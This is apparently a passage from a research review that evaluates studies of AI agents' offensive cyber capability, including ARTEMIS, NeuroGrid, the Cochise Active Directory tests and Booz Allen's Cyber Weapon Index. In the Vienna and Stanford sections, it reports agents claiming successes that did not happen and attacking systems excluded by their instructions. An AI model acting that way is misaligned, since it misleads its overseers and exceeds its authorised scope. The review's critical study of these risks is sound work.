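A third change was that the researchers ran Claude Code themselves in the retest, whereas the trial measured recruited participants. They avoided giving it expert advice, but they already knew that the challenges could be solved and were familiar with the test environment. They were probably also better than a beginner at recognising when a process had hung. These advantages seem small compared with the gap in results, but they make the retest an imperfect substitute for a trial of novices with agents.

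### No human control group and no defenders

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out some attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. This is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. The retest had no human control group and did not test how many novices would succeed with the agent, so it did not measure uplift from agents.

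The inference is still plausible for these challenges. If a simple request is enough, a person's lack of hacking knowledge should matter much less than it did in the trial. Some beginners might fail to install the program or give up when it hangs, but Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to quickly become easier, partly because chatbots can help with it.

To measure the effect properly, researchers could randomly assign novices to an agent, a chat assistant using the same model, or a search engine. Comparing the agent with the chat assistant would show how much it matters that the model acts by itself, and comparing each with the search engine would give the uplift. If the agent group succeeded 90 percent of the time and the other groups 10 percent, ten people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

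The more serious limit is that the targets had known kinds of weakness and nobody was watching for an attack or trying to stop it. Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, meaning those without the updates that fix known flaws, if they can't already. Novices used to depend on more skilled programmers to write attack code, but an agent can now write and run it on demand.

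How far this applies to Active Directory depends on the network. Attackers can get in through old software, but many Active Directory weaknesses come from permissive settings and badly assigned permissions, which an update may not correct. An agent that is good at exploiting unpatched software may not be as good at finding which of several thousand accounts has more access than it should.

An attack on such a network also gives defenders several chances to notice the intruder, because each new login or change of permissions can leave a record. In an exercise without active defenders, an agent can make a hundred detectable mistakes and still succeed, but on a monitored network one of those mistakes might lead the security team to disable the account. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure any advantage this gives them. They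 call for evaluations with active defenders, which would be more realistic but more expensive, and whose results would depend partly on the defenders' skill.

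## Skilled people and AI compared in a competition and on a live network

RAND tested people below expert level, so its trial does not show what AI does for skilled attackers. Two comparisons from late 2025 included skilled people. Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta had used, gave AI agents and human teams the same challenges in its NeuroGrid competition. A few weeks later, researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI published a comparison of AI agents and professional testers on a working university network.

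Neither target was an Active Directory network, and neither organiser gave AI to a random half of the participants. The two comparisons are most informative about speed, cost and agents' mistakes.

### A threefold advantage at NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. *Neurogrid CTF*, a competitor's account (0ca, 2025), lists challenges in nine subjects, including cryptography, web security and forensics. None of the nine was about attacking a company network.

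The main results come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, a March 2026 briefing for security executives. It covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| Teams compared | AI teams / human-only teams | Solve-rate advantage of AI teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 120 / 958 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
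| Top 25% | about 30 / 240 | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | about 12 / 96 | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | about 6 / 48 | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The team counts in the lower rows are based on the assumption that Hack The Box applied each percentage to the active teams. If it did, the "elite" AI results come from about six teams.

Hack The Box calculated the solve-rate advantage by dividing the AI teams' success rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaging the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. Suppose that 50 percent of AI teams and 40 percent of human teams solve one challenge, while 5 percent and 1 percent solve another. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1, but the AI teams have solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team as the human teams.

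Hack The Box also reports solve rates of 27 percent for AI teams and 16 percent for human-only teams, a 1.7-fold advantage. In the briefing, these figures cover teams that completed at least one challenge, but the company's press release gives 16 percent as the rate for "top human-only teams". Under the briefing's definition, much of the threefold gap comes from teams that solved nothing, which made up more than half of the active human-only teams and just over a quarter of the AI teams.

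The speed figures compare the median times of the teams that solved each challenge. The briefing does not state when the clock started, which could greatly affect the comparison. 0ca divided the challenges among six machines running at once. If Hack The Box timed every solution from the start of the competition, a human team that took the challenges one after another would look slow on the later ones, even if it solved each one quickly.

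The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. 0ca lists three challenges that no AI team solved. But the human event had eight times as many active teams, so it was more likely to include an exceptional one.

### Did weaker teams gain the most or fall behind?

Press accounts of the results seem to contradict each other. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the solve-rate advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), gives the opposite impression.

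The view that weaker teams gained most from AI is based on their solve rate, while the view that AI held them back is based on the time they took. In its press release, Hack The Box claims both that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges and that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower.

Both can be true because, as in RAND's trial, only those who finish have a completion time. Weak teams that succeed slowly with an agent therefore make the AI side look slower. An attacker who has time to wait would still prefer the agent.

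Tang and colleagues saw behaviour in their university competition that could produce this pattern. Many contestants had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks as time pressure grew. Delegating whole tasks worked better for experts than for beginners, but some beginners used the assistant to learn what they were missing and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted.

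Sources disagree on whether AI teams were faster on average. Help Net Security reports that they were marginally slower across all teams that solved challenges, while the briefing reports that they were 1.4 times as fast. The two may have used different averages, since a few very slow solutions raise a mean but hardly affect a median. Help Net Security gives no figure that would settle this.

The solve-rate evidence that weaker teams gained most is also indirect, because the briefing has no separate figure for the lowest-ranked teams. Hack The Box infers this gain from the way the AI teams' advantage shrinks as the comparison narrows to better teams. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because if a human team solves 20 of 36 challenges, an AI team can solve at most 1.8 times as many.

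A more serious problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI had influenced. A beginner with an excellent agent could finish near the top and count as elite, while an expert whose agent kept getting stuck could count as weak. The fourfold speed advantage is therefore between the most successful agents and the most successful people, and it doesn't show how much faster an elite hacker becomes with AI.

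The security firm OtterSec, in its appeal *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, also argues that AI helps weaker players most. It says that players of low and middling skill now get similar results, and that only the most talented still stand out. Novices also gained more in RAND's trial, but the NeuroGrid figures cannot confirm OtterSec's view.

Hack The Box sells training for security staff and tests AI agents, and in the briefing it advises companies to invest in training. That is a reason to treat its interpretation of the figures with care, though it does not make the figures wrong. The company calls the gain for beginners a "productivity illusion", saying they solve more without becoming more skilled, but the briefing includes no measurements of learning. The "early career", "mid career" and "elite" groups are also based on rankings and challenge difficulty, with no data on the participants'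 jobs.

### The AI teams chose to be AI teams

Self-selection occurs when people choose their own group. The groups may then differ in skill, motivation or money as well as in their use of AI, and any of these could affect the result.

A hypothetical competition shows how large the effect can be. Committed teams solve 30 percent of the challenges and casual teams solve 5 percent, whether or not they use AI. If 60 percent of the AI teams are committed, the AI teams solve 20 percent of the challenges on average. If only 20 percent of the human teams are committed, the human teams average 10 percent. The AI teams appear twice as good only because more of them are committed.

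The leading AI teams at NeuroGrid were unusual. The winner, Alias Robotics, builds hacking agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used earlier competitions to improve its system so that it could recover from errors and keep running for days. The system used the company's own model, with others in support, and solved 15 challenges in the first hour. An experienced attacker with a subscription to a chat assistant would have none of this engineering.

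0ca, who had also built an agent before the event, came fifth. 0ca began with a free model, moved on to more expensive ones and regretted being too cautious with money. On the last day, 0ca switched to OpenAI's programming agent Codex and solved four more challenges, two of them hard. The result therefore depended on the entrant's budget and willingness to try several products, as well as on the technology.

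0ca's account also raises doubts about the phrase "AI-augmented teams". Hack The Box describes people working with AI, but 0ca describes an AI-only contest and mostly just started agents and encouraged them when they gave up. In one phase, 0ca worked more interactively with a model. NeuroGrid seems to have compared people mainly with supervised agents, and only partly with people using AI help.

The human entrants were also mixed. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports competing alone and finishing in the top four, so at least one "team" was a single person. The briefing does not explain how Hack The Box checked that human-only teams avoided AI. Secret AI use by those teams would have made the measured AI advantage too small, as would a tendency for the best hackers to enter the human event. Self-selection could push the result in either direction, and the published figures do not show which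 effect was larger.

In a larger competition in 2026, teams could register accounts for agents. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one, but only 54 teams in the whole event did. Simply comparing the results of teams with and without agents could mislead, because agent accounts earned just 4.6 percent of all points. Hack The Box accepts that the association does not prove that agents caused the stronger results.

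Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* draws the more natural conclusion that the teams that brought AI help were those that needed it least. The Hack The Box rules for the event also discouraged autonomous solving, so the agents' small share of points is a poor guide to what they could have done.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a university network

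*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real network of about 8,000 machines. Jones (2025) identifies it as Stanford's computer science network in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Lin and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

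Most of the ten professionals held certificates in offensive security, and several had discovered critical flaws in widely used software. Each received $2,000 and was asked to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities, starting with the permissions of a student account. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a harness they had built for long security tests. ARTEMIS has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

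The researchers scored every valid finding and added up the results:

*score = difficulty of finding the flaw + difficulty of exploiting it + severity points*

Severity points ranged from 1 for minor information to 8 for a critical flaw. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of adding the full amount.

| Tester | Valid findings / submissions | Total score |
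|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 / 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 / 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings.

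The scores come from a single run of each version, though, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. They explain in an appendix that they designed a second version of the harness after studying how one of the strongest professionals had approached this network, but they do not state which scored run used that version. If the run that came second used it, ARTEMIS may have benefited from what its designers had learned on the same target.

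### The $18 agent was not the one that came second

Security Boulevard's headline *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combines the price of one version of the agent with the success of another. The $18 version, which used GPT-5 throughout, outscored five of the ten professionals, not most of them. The version that came second cost $59 an hour in model fees, almost the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional.

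The cost difference looks smaller still per valid finding. Over the ten scored hours, each valid finding cost about $66 with the stronger version of ARTEMIS, $30 with the cheaper version, and $87 with the professionals, if each professional worked ten hours at $60 an hour. The ARTEMIS figures leave out the staff who watched it in case it did any damage and the time needed to check its false reports. The professionals' figure also leaves out some costs, because the $60 rate is based on an average salary and doesn't include an employer's other expenses.

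A criminal group might care less about an AI agent's hourly price than about how easily it could run more of them. It can start ten agents in an afternoon, but finding ten more skilled people willing to commit crimes would take much longer. The study did not test ten agents at once, but its results suggest that a group could do more work without adding staff at the same rate.

### False alarms and a missed way in

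The researchers rejected two of the professionals' 71 submissions, two of 11 from the stronger version of ARTEMIS, and five of 11 from the cheaper version, including a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this at once.

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical tools. Eight of the professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS examined the same product but reported only minor faults before moving on. Working through text commands sometimes helped, though. ARTEMIS got into an older server that modern browsers would not open, which none of the professionals managed to do.

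Lin and colleagues then gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, so they concluded that its main difficulty was recognising what was worth pursuing. A skilled operator might be able to supply that judgement. But the hints came from researchers who already knew the answers, so the experiment probably overstates what an operator could add on an unfamiliar network.

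### Agents that refused, stalled or stopped early

The existing agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Claude Code and MAPTA, a system for testing websites, refused the task. Incalmo, a research system for attacks on several machines, stalled while still exploring the network. None of the three found anything. Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to Jones, and CyAgent, a simpler research harness, finished in under two hours with either underlying model.

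GPT-5 scored very differently depending on the harness, with 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of separate hacking puzzles, it solved 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS seems to have helped the model organise a long search rather than solve individual problems, so a test with short puzzles would have missed most of that benefit.

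The results also show that what a chatbot can do depends on the particular product. Claude Code would have refused this task in 2025, although the same underlying model did much of the work in the version of ARTEMIS that came second. The models are now more than a year old, and RAND's retest suggests that newer ones would need less help from a specialised harness.

### Few Windows machines and no domain to take over

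Lin and colleagues describe the network as mostly Unix-based, with "a small number of Windows machines", but do not give a count or percentage. A Linux-based system handled logins, so the testers had no Windows domain to take over.

The scoring rewarded separate findings, but an attack on Active Directory usually requires an intruder to use one foothold to gain the next. ARTEMIS was weaker at this than the best professionals, who more often used a flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere. Its second place is therefore better evidence that an agent can search a large network for weaknesses than that it could complete an attack chain.

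The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In a real intrusion, an agent that probes several machines at once might attract attention sooner than a careful person. The human testers also may not have had enough time to show their full ability, since they had ten hours and professional tests usually last one or two weeks.

### Replacing a professional or helping one

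Comparing an agent's score with a professional's does not measure uplift. If a professional finds seven flaws and an agent finds nine, the two together might find from nine to 16, depending on how many they both found. They could find fewer than nine if the professional spent hours checking false reports. Lin and colleagues did not test professionals working with agents. Their published instructions do not mention AI tools, so some of the professionals may already have used an assistant.

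The study tentatively suggests that if an agent can do much of a professional's work after a simple instruction, less skilled people could gain a lot from it, provided they can obtain and run it. The same agent might give an expert little new capability but let them cover more targets. The NeuroGrid results are consistent with both possibilities, but they can't be used to separate either effect from differences between the entrants.

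*Beyond Automation* (2026) uses a design that could directly measure how working with a language model affects people. The researchers paired 40 participants mainly by their experience of security testing, and secondarily by their experience with language models. They then randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with a model and the other to work without one, so neither a participant's enthusiasm for AI nor a company's engineering budget could determine who got the help.

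The researchers also ran an agent without a human partner, and it failed to gain a foothold on any machine in the internal network. This is a much worse result for autonomous agents than ARTEMIS's second place, but the targets and scoring were different, and ARTEMIS started with a student account and access to the university's private network.

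## Tests in laboratory Active Directory networks, 2025 to 2026

Other researchers have tested AI agents on practice networks with a Windows domain to take over, which participants did not have in NeuroGrid or the Stanford network. The agents had no human help during the attack. In the first test, in early 2025, the best agent stole one to three accounts in two hours. By 2026, several models could take over a whole practice network. These tests are the most direct evidence of what models can do in Active Directory, but none measured how much a chat assistant helps a person.

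### Five Windows servers and an agent

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien in Vienna, used a free practice network called the Game of Active Directory. It has five Windows servers in three domains, 33 accounts, and background activity that imitates employees at work. Its makers deliberately gave it many insecure settings, so an attacker has several ways to make progress.

The agent, Cochise, started with control of a Linux machine inside the network. It also had a list of possible user names and a standard list of common passwords, but no working login. Its planner keeps a written plan of the attack and chooses the next task. Its executor turns that task into commands, runs them, reads the results and reports back to the planner. The executor keeps no memory between tasks, so the planner has to pass on any password or other detail that the next task requires.

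Nobody helped the agent during a run, but the researchers had included advice in its instructions on avoiding common mistakes with particular programs. One of the researchers is a professional security tester, and a beginner would not have known to add this advice.

An account counted as compromised only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used another form of its credentials. Professional testers read the logs and could check the agent's claims on the network itself.

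### Accounts but no domains in 2025

The first version of the study covers six two-hour runs, with OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. Two runs compromised three accounts each, one compromised two, and the other three compromised one each, for an average of 1.8. Separate runs often compromised the same accounts, so these 11 successes involved only five different ones.

Happe and Cito put the average cost at $17.47 per compromised account. They calculated the cost per account for each of the six runs and then averaged the results, so the expensive runs with only one success count heavily. Dividing the total bill of about $139 by the 11 successes gives about $12.60. Both figures are low compared with the $100 to $300 an hour they say a professional tester usually charges. But no professional attacked the same network, so what a person would have cost per account is unknown.

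On average, 35.9 percent of the agent's commands were invalid, usually because it had used a program incorrectly. One password-cracking program failed 94 percent of the time. The agent often recovered by reading the error message and trying again, but sometimes it spent five or more tasks in a row on one unproductive idea. The planner also failed to pass on passwords that the agent had already found.

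The testers who reviewed the logs found that some of the failed attacks would have worked with one small change, such as a different target server. The agent also left an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored per run. A competent person working with the agent might have used several of them to compromise accounts, though the study did not test this.

The agent also did things that conventional scanning software does not. It read ordinary documents in shared folders for hints, and when it noticed that the user names came from *Game of Thrones*, it suggested passwords on the same theme. This is an example of specificity, since the advice fitted the actual target, although the theme was unusually easy to spot.

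The peer-reviewed version, which Happe and Cito published in August 2025, compares five model set-ups, with six runs each. The combination of o1 and GPT-4o was again the best, with 1.83 accounts per run at $17.56 each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.83. Both set-ups use "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models without this feature, GPT-4o alone and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, averaged 0.33.

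Over six runs, averages of 0.83 and 0.33 amount to five accounts and two, a difference chance could easily produce. The gap between 11 accounts and two is harder to explain by chance, so the evidence that reasoning helped comes mainly from the most expensive set-up. DeepSeek-V3 cost only 26 cents per run, which would be about 78 cents per account. An attacker with plenty of time might prefer DeepSeek-V3 to o1, despite its much lower success rate.

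The fifth model, Alibaba's Qwen3, was small enough to run on a single rented graphics processor. According to a summary of the published study, it regularly reported successful attacks that had not happened, failed to add its results to the plan and attacked systems that its instructions had excluded.

Happe and Cito also published a "replication report" in March 2026, which is a guide to the software and logs that other researchers would need to repeat the experiment. It is not an independent replication. According to the report, they ran each set-up until two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads. The slowest set-up needed six runs, so they ran all five six times. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent can discover, but six runs are too few to measure its success rate precisely.

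The report also advises rebuilding the practice network after every run, because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. An intruder could not rebuild a real network, and any damage might alert the organisation.

The 2025 results describe compromised accounts but no takeover of a whole domain. The published study's summary lists full domain control as an open question.

### All three domains in 2026

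*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, May 2026) reports five runs each with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same practice network. All ten runs took over at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model took over all three of the network's domains.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of each model's reliability. If three succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The result for a single domain is firmer because, assuming the two models are equally capable, ten successes in ten runs would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 74 percent.

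| | o1 and GPT-4o, first version | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs that took over all three domains | None reported | 3 | 3 |
| Accounts compromised per hour | About 0.9 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Cost per hour | About $12 | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Average cost per account | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |

The fall in the cost per account exaggerates the improvement. Taking over a domain controller exposes the credentials of every account in the domain, so an agent that gets that far may compromise many times as many accounts as a slightly worse one that stops just short. The number of domains taken over is a better measure of progress.

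The agent had also changed. In 2025, it passed information from one task to the next only through the planner's written plan, and passwords got lost. The 2026 version has a separate store where both the planner and the executor record findings and compromised accounts. Happe and Cito attribute the agent's attacking ability to the models, because the harness is only 630 lines of code. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from the harness, because the new store deals with one of the main faults of the earlier version. The paper does not include results for the 2025 models in the 2026 harness.

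Another possible explanation is that the newer models had learned about this network in training. The Game of Active Directory is public, and walkthroughs of it have been published. In 2025, Happe and Cito looked for cases in which a model skipped a step or used a password it could not have learned during the run, and found none. *Cochise* does not describe a similar check for the 2026 models, which had more recent training data. General skill could explain all ten takeovers, but a test on a network with no published solutions would be stronger evidence of it.

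Happe and Cito compare the practice network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. They think the practice network now leaves little room to measure further progress, and suggest using networks with fewer weaknesses, several separate sections or active defenders. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on its own simulated company networks.

### How the Cyber Weapon Index scores an intrusion

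The US government contractor Booz Allen published a broader comparison, *The Offensive Frontier*, on 2 September 2026. It introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time. Booz Allen gave the models no menu of tools or other supporting software because it wanted to measure the models alone.

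The index averages two scores. The more useful one here measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on an Active Directory network, from scanning the network to full control of the domain. The other measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, which has little to do with taking over a badly configured directory.

Booz Allen used network traffic, security logs, the domain controllers' records, intrusion sensors and the transcript of the attack to decide which stages a model had reached. This is more reliable than basing the score on a model's own account. Qwen3's accounts in Vienna had included made-up successes, and ARTEMIS's at Stanford had included a login that never happened.

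Each model attacked both from a foothold, such as a stolen employee login, and from outside with no credentials. Attacking from outside tests the entry stage, which Happe and Cito's assumed-breach design leaves out.

Some of the scores for the intrusion half of the index are below.

| Model | Intrusion score | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | Control of the domain |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 56 | Control of the domain |
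| Grok-4.5 | 55 | Control of the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Obtaining credentials |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | Control of the domain |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34 | Initial access |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | Initial access |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9 | None |

Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 took control of the domain and Opus 4.8 only obtained credentials. This is probably because the score depends on how reliably a model reaches each stage, while the last column records its best result. A model that gets far once and then fails several times would have a modest score.

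Booz Allen does not publish the number of points for each stage or the number of attempts per model. "Every attempt" could therefore mean three attempts or thirty, and three would be much weaker evidence.

### From one model to three

The September report's main finding was that only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, could carry out the whole attack. With a stolen login, it became network administrator in every attempt. It also took over the network from outside without credentials, which no other model managed, according to Booz Allen.

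The same report counts four models that reached full control of the domain. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a commentary for security staff, was puzzled by this and concluded that a model must take control reliably to get full marks. Under that reading, one of the 18 models took control reliably and four did so at least once. An attacker who can easily try again might care more about the second figure, if a failed attempt does not alert anyone.

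Booz Allen soon added tests of newer models in an addendum. The updated edition reprints the original report unchanged, but the addendum replaces its rankings where noted. As Sanabria reads the new charts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got full marks, as Mythos had, and three other models occasionally completed the attack. One of the three was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without going through a provider.

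By 28 October, Booz Allen had expanded the index to 30 models and placed three at the highest level. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full administrative control in every attempt under both conditions. The highest intrusion score among American models was still 86, so even complete success apparently does not earn 100 points. The highest Chinese intrusion score had risen from 47 to 70, and it again belonged to a model that users can run on their own computers.

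In September, Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete the attack within six months. After eight weeks, three of 30 had completed it. That result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, partly because the company keeps adding models to the list.

A high score in the October results may not reflect what an ordinary subscriber can do. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where Booz Allen had no privileged account with the provider, and the company notes that every American frontier provider it tested now restricts such attacks in some way. This suggests that at least some of the successful American models ran with special permission. The low scores of models that refused reflect the refusal, so their ability remains unknown.

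### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Booz Allen concluded that a harness can matter as much as the model, or more, though its ranking leaves harnesses out. Testing this requires comparisons that change only the harness or only the model.

A harness would probably help. Many of the Vienna agent's failures in 2025 came from mistyping commands, losing passwords between tasks and returning to the same idea, rather than from a lack of knowledge. A harness can check the commands, store the passwords and stop the agent after several failures. The same model may then get much further if it already knows how an attack works.

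A 2025 experiment supports this more directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, the system that later stalled on the Stanford network. It converts a model's general instructions into working commands. Anthropic reports that models with Incalmo fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four others, but failed almost completely without it. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) adds that small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded fully in five networks with Incalmo, while larger models without it failed entirely.

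Booz Allen bases its conclusion on a similar result, in which Claude Sonnet "rivaled" the performance of Claude Mythos when given an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th of 18, and reports that the harness closed a 67-point gap.

The evidence does not establish that figure. The 67 points are the difference between the two models on the whole index, half of which concerns finding flaws in software. Booz Allen does not report Sonnet's score with the harness or the number of attempts, and it does not describe the harness. If "rivaled" refers only to the intrusion test, the gap was 59 points, from 27 to 86. Replacing Sonnet with Mythos would close the same gap without a harness, so in that comparison the harness helped about as much as the better model, not more.

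Some of Sonnet's gain over the bare test may come from fewer refusals with the harness rather than greater skill. Booz Allen observes that a model may refuse an attack in one configuration and carry it out in another. The report does not separate the two effects.

The best models' results also limit how far Booz Allen's conclusion generalizes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in every attempt on Booz Allen's network without additional software, so a better harness could hardly have raised its success rate there, though it might have made the attack faster, cheaper or quieter. Happe and Cito note that complex early harnesses have gradually given way to simpler ones paired with more capable models, and they expect tasks to require less and less supporting software. They still see a use for elaborate harnesses with smaller models.

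Happe and Cito's own result with a very simple harness falls between these. In a pilot on the Vienna practice network, a minimal programming agent managed the first steps of an attack but did not progress through several stages. They rightly present this as a test of one model with one harness at one time, which does not prove that all simple harnesses fail.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) argues for a more elaborate design, using the same practice network. Its harness keeps a permanent record of what the agent has found, abandons attempts that take too long and blocks certain destructive actions. The paper compares this system with Cochise and emphasises that Cochise had been shown only to compromise accounts. That describes the 2025 results, but Happe and Cito had already reported taking over all three domains with a much simpler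 system when the paper appeared in October 2026.

How much the harness matters depends on the model and the target. It made a very large difference to the models of early 2025 and still seems to help mid-ranking models a great deal, but it matters much less on a network that the best models can already take over by themselves. For estimates of risk, the important difference between models and harnesses may be how they spread. A provider can restrict access to a hosted model, but anyone can copy a published harness and use it with any model they can obtain.

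### Weak networks, few attempts and a product to sell

The designers of a practice network decide how hard it is to take over. The Game of Active Directory has several routes to success deliberately built in. Booz Allen calls its network "production-grade" but does not list its weaknesses, so outsiders cannot judge how closely it resembles an ordinary company network. The Next Web describes it as a live corporate network, but Booz Allen describes it as a controlled test environment.

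A large organisation might have fewer obvious flaws, but it has thousands more accounts and permissions that have built up over years. That could make an attack harder, because the agent has more to search through, or easier, because somebody is more likely to have made a serious mistake. Tests on five servers cannot show which effect is larger.

It is also unclear how strong these networks' defenses were. Booz Allen calls its network "defended" and describes sensors that recorded the attacks, but does not describe a security team trying to stop them. Sanabria assumes there were no active defenders.

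Booz Allen reports that its coordinated defences reduced AI attackers' success by more than 95 percent. If that is accurate, the headline results describe networks without such defences. However, Booz Allen launched a product for this purpose on the day it published the index. As The Next Web points out, the figure supports the case for that product, and nobody has independently verified it.

Booz Allen sells defences, so it benefits if customers believe that attackers have become dangerous and that its product stops them. This does not make its results false, and its reliance on network records is better practice than accepting a model's output as proof. But readers cannot check the results without the number of attempts, the details of the network and the logs. Happe and Cito's tests are smaller but more useful in this respect, because their published code and logs let other researchers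 examine failures as well as successes.

Booz Allen also leaves out the cost of its runs. Sanabria argues that even a five-figure bill might discourage attackers. A bill that large looks unlikely for a simple network, since Gemini 3 Flash cost less than $2 an hour in the Vienna tests. But a larger network with fewer weaknesses could require far more attempts.

### Why an agent's success is not a chat user's gain

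These tests had no human participants, so they cannot measure uplift. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time could greatly help somebody who would otherwise have no chance, but add nothing for a professional who would have succeeded anyway.

The lack of a human comparison group matters particularly on the Game of Active Directory, because new security testers use it for training. A patient beginner with a published walkthrough might also take over all three domains in several days, in which case the agent's main advantage would be speed. On an unfamiliar network with no walkthrough, the same agent might give the beginner a new ability, but researchers cannot distinguish these cases without testing people.

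A chat user would also have to run each command by hand. In the first Vienna experiment, Cochise issued about 200 commands in an average run, roughly one every 35 seconds, and more than a third failed. The agent tried again, but a beginner might not know whether the command, the target or their own typing had caused the failure, and might give up.

In other ways, a person could do better than the agent. An experienced user would notice that the assistant had suggested the wrong server, and would remember a password found ten minutes earlier. A competent user could correct mistakes like the near misses in the Vienna logs. An agent's failure therefore does not prove that a chat assistant based on the same model would be useless. Where an agent succeeds, a beginner still might not be able to repeat the attack through chat.

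The successful runs show that the models contain enough knowledge to attack a weak Active Directory network. In 2025, it was uncertain whether they contained enough to get beyond the first few accounts. If a person using a current model through chat still fails, the cause is now less likely to be a gap in the model's knowledge than refusals, poor communication or the person's own limits.

The difference between an agent and a chat assistant also matters less if users can easily switch between them. Sperisen and colleagues used an ordinary commercial agent, and the Vienna harness is free and short enough to read in one sitting. Happe and Cito acknowledge that the harness could also help malicious users, but argue that they usually rely on ready-made attack tools and that the dangerous ability lies in the models. They were still especially concerned by how much off-the-shelf models had improved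 between their two studies.

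## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

AISI, the government body for which RAND ran its trial, tests agents on its own simulated company networks. Unlike Booz Allen, it has no defensive product to sell. In April 2026, it reported that one model had completed The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. In December, it reported that two newer models had solved Zero Energy, a better protected network, in every run that finished.

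### From separate puzzles to whole networks

AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It first questioned them in chat, then gave them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model proves that it has solved a problem by finding a hidden token. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the exercises AISI had adapted from public competitions were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and they hardly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

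*Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security company SpecterOps, includes AISI's thanks to the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

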